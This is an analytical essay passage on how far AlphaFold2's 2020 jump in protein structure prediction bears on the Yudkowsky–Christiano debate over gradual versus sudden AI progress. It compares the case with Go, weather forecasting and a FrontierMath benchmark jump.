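| New structures whose papers cite AlphaFold2, as a share of all new structures | How far the tool has spread | The researchers might have solved the same structures without it |
| Output of researchers who use AlphaFold2 and of similar researchers who don't | Whether users became more productive after they adopted it | Ambitious or well-funded laboratories may adopt new tools first |
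| Research on proteins that gained their first good structure from AlphaFold2 and on proteins that already had one, before and after 2021 | Whether a new prediction drew more research to a protein | Researchers may have switched from one kind of protein to the other, leaving the total unchanged |

The last comparison gives the strongest evidence of cause, because DeepMind released predictions for nearly all known proteins at about the same time, whether or not anyone was about to study them. But it can't show whether biology as a whole sped up. If a thousand biologists move from well-studied proteins to neglected ones, research on the neglected ones will rise even if the field's total output doesn't. That shift could still be a benefit, since the neglected proteins may have more left to discover.

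## What does the episode show about sudden AI progress?

AlphaFold2 shows that one team can put a field years ahead of its trend in a single step, even in a contest with about a hundred entries. It is much weaker evidence of how often this happens, since people discuss it only because accuracy jumped. It has still become a standard example in the long debate about whether powerful AI will arrive gradually.

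### Two views of how AI improves

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, by the blogger Scott Alexander at Astral Codex Ten, traces the argument to a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later took over Hanson's gradualist side. He predicts that world output will double within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a four-year doubling would be extraordinary, but it would give governments time to react. Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast transition about a one-in-three chance.

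His reasoning is economic. Before anyone can build an extremely capable system, someone can build a slightly worse one that would already be worth a great deal, so investors would have paid for the worse one first. As money and people enter a field, they use up the easy improvements, leaving a long series of small steps that outsiders can extrapolate.

Yudkowsky accepts that precursors exist but denies that their effects must be nearly as large as those of the advances they precede. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of a written exchange that September, he gives the example of a nuclear reactor. If each neutron causes 0.999 further neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, but in an almost identical design where the figure is 1.001, it grows without limit. He also points to chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's machinery but have had far less than a tenth of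 humanity's effect on the world.

### What each of them said about AlphaFold2

In an earlier essay, Christiano had asked for historical examples of sudden progress from a missing insight. Yudkowsky's list included fission weapons, the Wright brothers, the Go program AlphaGo and AlphaFold2, which he described as "shocking the heck out of everyone in the field of protein folding". He thought AlphaFold2's pieces probably had precedents scattered around the AI field, and that DeepMind's real secret was knowing how to combine them.

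The record supports the first half of that explanation. The second half is too strong if it means that others lacked the skill, because Baker's group built RoseTTAFold once it had an outline of AlphaFold2's method.

Yudkowsky also used the case against Hanson, saying that a gradualist would have expected somebody to have "a precursor 90% as good as AlphaFold 2" before DeepMind built it. The CASP14 scores contradict that expectation. On difficult targets, the best models from all other groups averaged 79% of AlphaFold2's GDT_TS. On the stricter GDT_HA, the strongest rivals reached about half of AlphaFold2's median for free-modelling targets.

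Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold2, unlike AlphaFold1, was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding protein structures, but that neither had had much real-world impact by 2021 because regulation, not science, sets the pace of medicine. He took this to show that crossing a technical threshold can matter a great deal to a field but have little effect on the economy.

Asked whether AlphaFold2 had already fulfilled Yudkowsky's prediction of prototypes that jump to great impact, Christiano answered, "I have no idea what AlphaFold 2 is good for". He said he didn't know how many people worked on the problem either, and guessed that the value was "pretty small". He would be surprised by a research project whose value greatly exceeds its cost, but not by a value of ten times the cost "in a given case that was selected for working well".

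Gradualists sometimes credit him with a broader defence than that, but he didn't say that AlphaFold2 was on trend, or that protein structure prediction was a neglected field. His test is also hard to apply, because DeepMind hasn't published what the project cost. If the 34 people Jumper lists for AlphaFold2 each cost $1 million a year for two years, computing included, the project cost $68 million and his limit is $680 million. If an experimental structure costs $1 million, AlphaFold2 would have to be worth as much as 680 of them to reach that limit. It plausibly is, given how many researchers use it, but its measurable effect on biology is still too uncertain to say.

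### Was protein structure prediction a neglected field?

The natural gradualist reply to AlphaFold2 is to apply Christiano's more general claim that big jumps happen mostly in areas where few people work. He made this case about Go a week later, when Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, joined his discussion with Yudkowsky. The three spent some time discussing how large the Go jump had been.

Christiano estimated that Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. By DeepMind's figures, its later system, which he calls AlphaZero, was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012.

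- Years of progress at the earlier rate: 3,200 / 200 = 16
- Years that had actually passed: about 5
- Years ahead of trend: 16 − 5 = 11

He thought extra hardware and inflated ratings explained part of the gap, and his best guess was ten years. His explanation was that "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". By contrast, he saw slow, laborious progress without big jumps in translation, self-driving cars and image recognition, where many people work.

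The same calculation puts AlphaFold2 between one and five years ahead. Go was the more neglected problem and had the larger jump, as Christiano's claim implies. Two cases are very little evidence, though, and the comparison is tilted in his favor because Elo ratings have no maximum, while GDT_TS stops at 100 and would have hidden part of any larger advance.

Structure prediction looks fairly crowded, judging by the number of competitors. CASP13 ranked 98 predictors, although they came from fewer than 98 laboratories because some laboratories enter several times, for instance with a human team and a server. The problem had also attracted first-rate scientists for decades. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi names eight researchers outside DeepMind whom he considers at least as capable as himself, and says he is listing only people he knows.

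The field looks much emptier when measured by money and engineering. Academic groups had almost no professional engineers, and drug companies, which had the most to gain, were mostly absent. *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*, by automatic-ally, summarises a critique of the field after the 2018 round that blames company laboratories in particular. According to the critique, they talked a great deal about fundamental research but did almost entirely incremental practical work. A well-funded team that cared about the basic problem therefore had many rivals, but few with comparable resources.

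Nintil's *Links (43)*, a blog post from just after CASP14, concludes that if outsiders could solve a problem that specialists had worked on for decades, there may be "free lunches" wherever better-equipped outsiders enter a new field. Christiano says something similar about Go, where the jump came when a large laboratory took over from individual programmers.

This explanation fits the timing badly. DeepMind's larger gain came two years after it entered the field, when every other group already knew it was competing and could copy AlphaFold1's method.

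Crowding may also matter less than the argument assumes. In another conversation from the same series, Rob Bensinger tells Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky that he doubts the premise that innovations almost always have little impact. He says that whether some much better algorithm exists is a fact about the physical world. The number of researchers doesn't change that fact, though it does affect how soon someone finds the algorithm and whether its parts appear one at a time.

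### Where does the field end?

A harder objection is that anyone can make a field look crowded or empty by moving its boundary. Yudkowsky notes that the Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all spending on ways to travel, and the first atomic pile a tiny part of military research. He adds that someone could have called AlphaGo's field crowded because companies were investing billions in better software. Christiano answers that software investment in general doesn't show how crowded Go was, and that very few people were working on it.

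That answer is reasonable, but it leaves him free to choose a narrow boundary after a jump and a wide one after steady progress. Structure prediction offers at least four choices:

| Where the boundary falls | Who worked inside it before CASP14 | Crowded? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding protein structures by any means | Experimental laboratories worldwide, which published about 15,000 structures in 2020 alone, and all the predictors | Very |
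| Predicting structures by computer | 98 entries at CASP13 | Fairly, but with little industrial money |
| Predicting distances between residues with deep networks | DeepMind, Xu's group, Baker's group and some others | Slightly |
| Predicting coordinates directly from an alignment with one network | DeepMind and a few groups with much less accurate systems | No |

Whether AlphaFold2 fits the rule that jumps happen in neglected fields depends on how broadly the field is defined. It is a clear exception under the broadest definition and a clear example under the narrowest. But nearly every new method has few people working on it when it is invented, so under the narrowest definition the rule would fit almost any jump that came from a new method.

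The fairest boundary for the field is probably the one people would have drawn beforehand, around everyone trying to raise the same score. For CASP that means the second row, a field with many competent competitors and modest funding. This makes AlphaFold2 a mild counterexample to the claim about neglect. It provides little evidence about fields with far more investment, which are the ones Christiano cares about. He expects total spending on building transformative AI to be about $10 trillion, so a field of university laboratories is a poor test of his prediction.

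### What made the problem favourable

Protein structure prediction suited machine learning unusually well for three reasons, all of which anyone could have seen before 2020.

Protein structure prediction had a fixed target. The input is a sequence, the output is a set of coordinates, and for most CASP proteins one structure is very nearly the right answer. Training can therefore measure the error in every predicted atom position against the experimental structure and reduce it directly. A goal such as "find a useful drug" gives no such signal for years.

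The training data already existed and were public, so any newcomer could start with the same examples as the leading specialists.

CASP's scoring was blind and specialists trusted it, so a company without a reputation in biology could prove itself within one summer. The 2020 jump looked sudden partly because people believed the result so quickly. A similar improvement in a field without such a test might have taken years of argument to establish.

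Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he would think if AI had become a big deal in ten years without reaching general intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he would imagine people had built neat things where self-play or "massively collectible datasets" could take a system a long way. On this view, AlphaFold2 is a success of ordinary machine learning on a suitable problem, and it is little evidence about whether general ability will arrive suddenly.

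Other problems have some of the same features, and CASP itself provides a useful comparison because it tests several of them in the same way:

| Problem | Fixed target | Public training data | Trusted test | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single protein chains | Yes | Plentiful | CASP | Jump in 2020 |
| Protein complexes | Yes | Fairly plentiful | CASP | Jump in 2022 |
| RNA structures | Yes | Very few structures | CASP | No jump; deep learning no better than older methods at CASP16 |
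| Drug-like molecules bound to proteins | Yes | Few public structures | CASP, with few and rather easy targets | Clear gains, often short of experiment |
| Global weather | Yes | Decades of records | Comparison with what happened | Accuracy near its trend, far lower cost |

RNA is the most informative row in the table. RNA structure prediction has the same kind of target and contest as protein structure prediction, but not the same wealth of public data. Its lack of a similar jump suggests that public data were necessary, although RNA's weaker evolutionary signal could also explain it. The three conditions were clearly not sufficient, since CASP had all of them during the decade when accuracy barely improved. They could have helped a forecaster say where a jump was possible, but not when it would come.

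### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting had all three features and a much larger established industry. Government centres forecast by simulating the physics of the atmosphere, and their accuracy improved steadily for decades. *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) puts the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast became as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier.

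Neural networks overtook these simulations on many measures in about 2022 and 2023. Huawei's Pangu-Weather was one of the first to do so. Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Accurate medium-range global weather forecasting with 3D neural networks*, found that it could typically forecast 10 to 15 hours further ahead than the leading European model with the same accuracy. At the simulations' rate of improvement of one day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year, that is about four to six years of progress.

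However, the comparison used the weather of 2018, and the team first published its results in 2022, by which time the physical models would have gained about four years of progress. Subtracting those four years leaves Pangu-Weather between zero and two years ahead of the trend, about the same as the lower estimates for AlphaFold2. Its advantage for humidity was larger, at more than 24 hours, which the same calculation converts to at least six years ahead. The team also trained and tested the network on the same kind of reconstructed weather record, which probably favours it a little.

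Pangu-Weather was only modestly more accurate than the simulation, but once trained it runs more than 10,000 times faster. The progress therefore looks much more sudden when measured by computing time per forecast than by accuracy.

Outsiders also had more warning than with proteins, because several teams had published networks that were less accurate than the simulations, and each new one came closer. This is how Christiano expects new methods to arrive. He allows that a new competitor improving at a faster rate can produce a giant win if people first use its method when it is already far better than the old one, but he bets that they will start when it is still slightly worse. AlphaFold2 also began slightly behind the old method, but only DeepMind could see that.

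### A benchmark that leapt and an index that didn't

The same progress in recent AI systems can look sudden on one measure and steady on another. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest part, rose from about 5% at launch in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra (QbitAI, September 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*).

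Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, barely changed pace. Epoch AI's undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the growth of the best score at about 15 points a year since April 2024. *GPT-6 Astra* (Epoch AI, September 2026) reports that the best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with Astra 13 months later, or about 16 points a year.

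The two results are compatible because a test of fixed difficulty responds to only a narrow range of ability. Suppose that a system's chance of solving a problem follows an S-shaped curve:

chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

If ability rises steadily by 17 points over the 14 months, a score of 5% at the start and 97.6% at the end requires k to be about 0.39. The scores in between would then look like this:

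| Months after July 2025 | Change in ability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | −7.3 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | +3.6 | 18% |
| 6 | +7.3 | 48% |
| 9 | +10.9 | 79% |
| 12 | +14.6 | 94% |
| 14 | +17.0 | 97.6% |

Only the two end scores are real, so the table illustrates the mechanism rather than recording what happened. The end scores aren't fully comparable either. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) cut the tier from 50 problems to 43 as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If some of the original answers were wrong, correct solutions to those problems would have scored nothing. The tier also has no scores from before July 2025, so nobody can calculate how many years ahead of trend the 2026 score was.

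This mechanism explains less of AlphaFold2's jump. GDT_TS gives partial credit for a roughly correct model, so the average rises long before any target is solved, yet it still rose by about 20 points in one round. The share of free-modelling targets with a near-experimental model is more like a FrontierMath score, because improving a model's GDT_TS from 60 to 85 does not raise that share.

Astral Codex Ten illustrates Yudkowsky's version of the point with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The step from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while the step from 66 to 200 transforms society. Someone who later found the right scale could describe both steps as perfectly regular.

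Christiano can fairly point to the index, which behaved as a trend-follower would expect. Yudkowsky replied to this kind of evidence in 2021 by saying that world output is so smooth because it adds up more small things than almost anything else. An index that averages many benchmarks gains some of its smoothness in the same way. He also predicted that the time an AI takes to go from first being competent at a narrow task to passing the best humans would keep shrinking, as he thought it had from chess to Go. The rise from 5% to nearly everything in fourteen months fits that prediction, although Christiano also expected such intervals to last years rather than decades.

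Cotra suggested that strong upward breaks on benchmarks should count in Yudkowsky's favour, especially breaks in the relation between a model's size and its performance. Christiano agreed that a big break in that relation would be significant evidence. The FrontierMath scores can't show whether one occurred, because they don't include how much extra computing the later systems used.

### The problem of a case chosen for its jump

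Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls much of this debate "reference class tennis", in which each side answers one historical analogy with another. Yudkowsky favours nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and AlphaFold2, while Christiano favours the Industrial Revolution, chess engines, computers and ships. Alexander adds that AlphaFold was a discontinuous improvement. This is true of its lead over other groups but doubtful by AI Impacts' ten-year standard.

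AlphaFold2 is weaker evidence that sudden jumps are common if people picked it as an example because it jumped. Suppose that 2% of scientific fields have a jump like AlphaFold2's in a given decade under one theory, and 20% under another. If someone picks a field at random and it jumps, that result is ten times as likely under the second theory as under the first. But if people look across 50 fields and discuss whichever one jumped, the chance of finding at least one jump is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%, under the first theory and almost 100% under the second. The example then favours the second theory by a factor of only about 1.6.

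AlphaFold2 still shows that such jumps can happen in a field with many able competitors. Measuring how often they happen requires a list of fields chosen before anyone knows the results. AI Impacts' case studies come closest to this, but its researchers deliberately looked for trends likely to contain jumps.

Christiano and colleagues discussed making such a list. Yudkowsky admitted that in 2015 he could not have said that Go would break above its trend, so a fair bet would have to cover a set of trends. Cotra proposed using several benchmarks at once, and Christiano offered to bet on any measure of how many rose above trend. Yudkowsky wanted odds that reflected how orderly he thought Christiano believed the world to be. He doubted they would get far, and the conversation moved on to other predictions.
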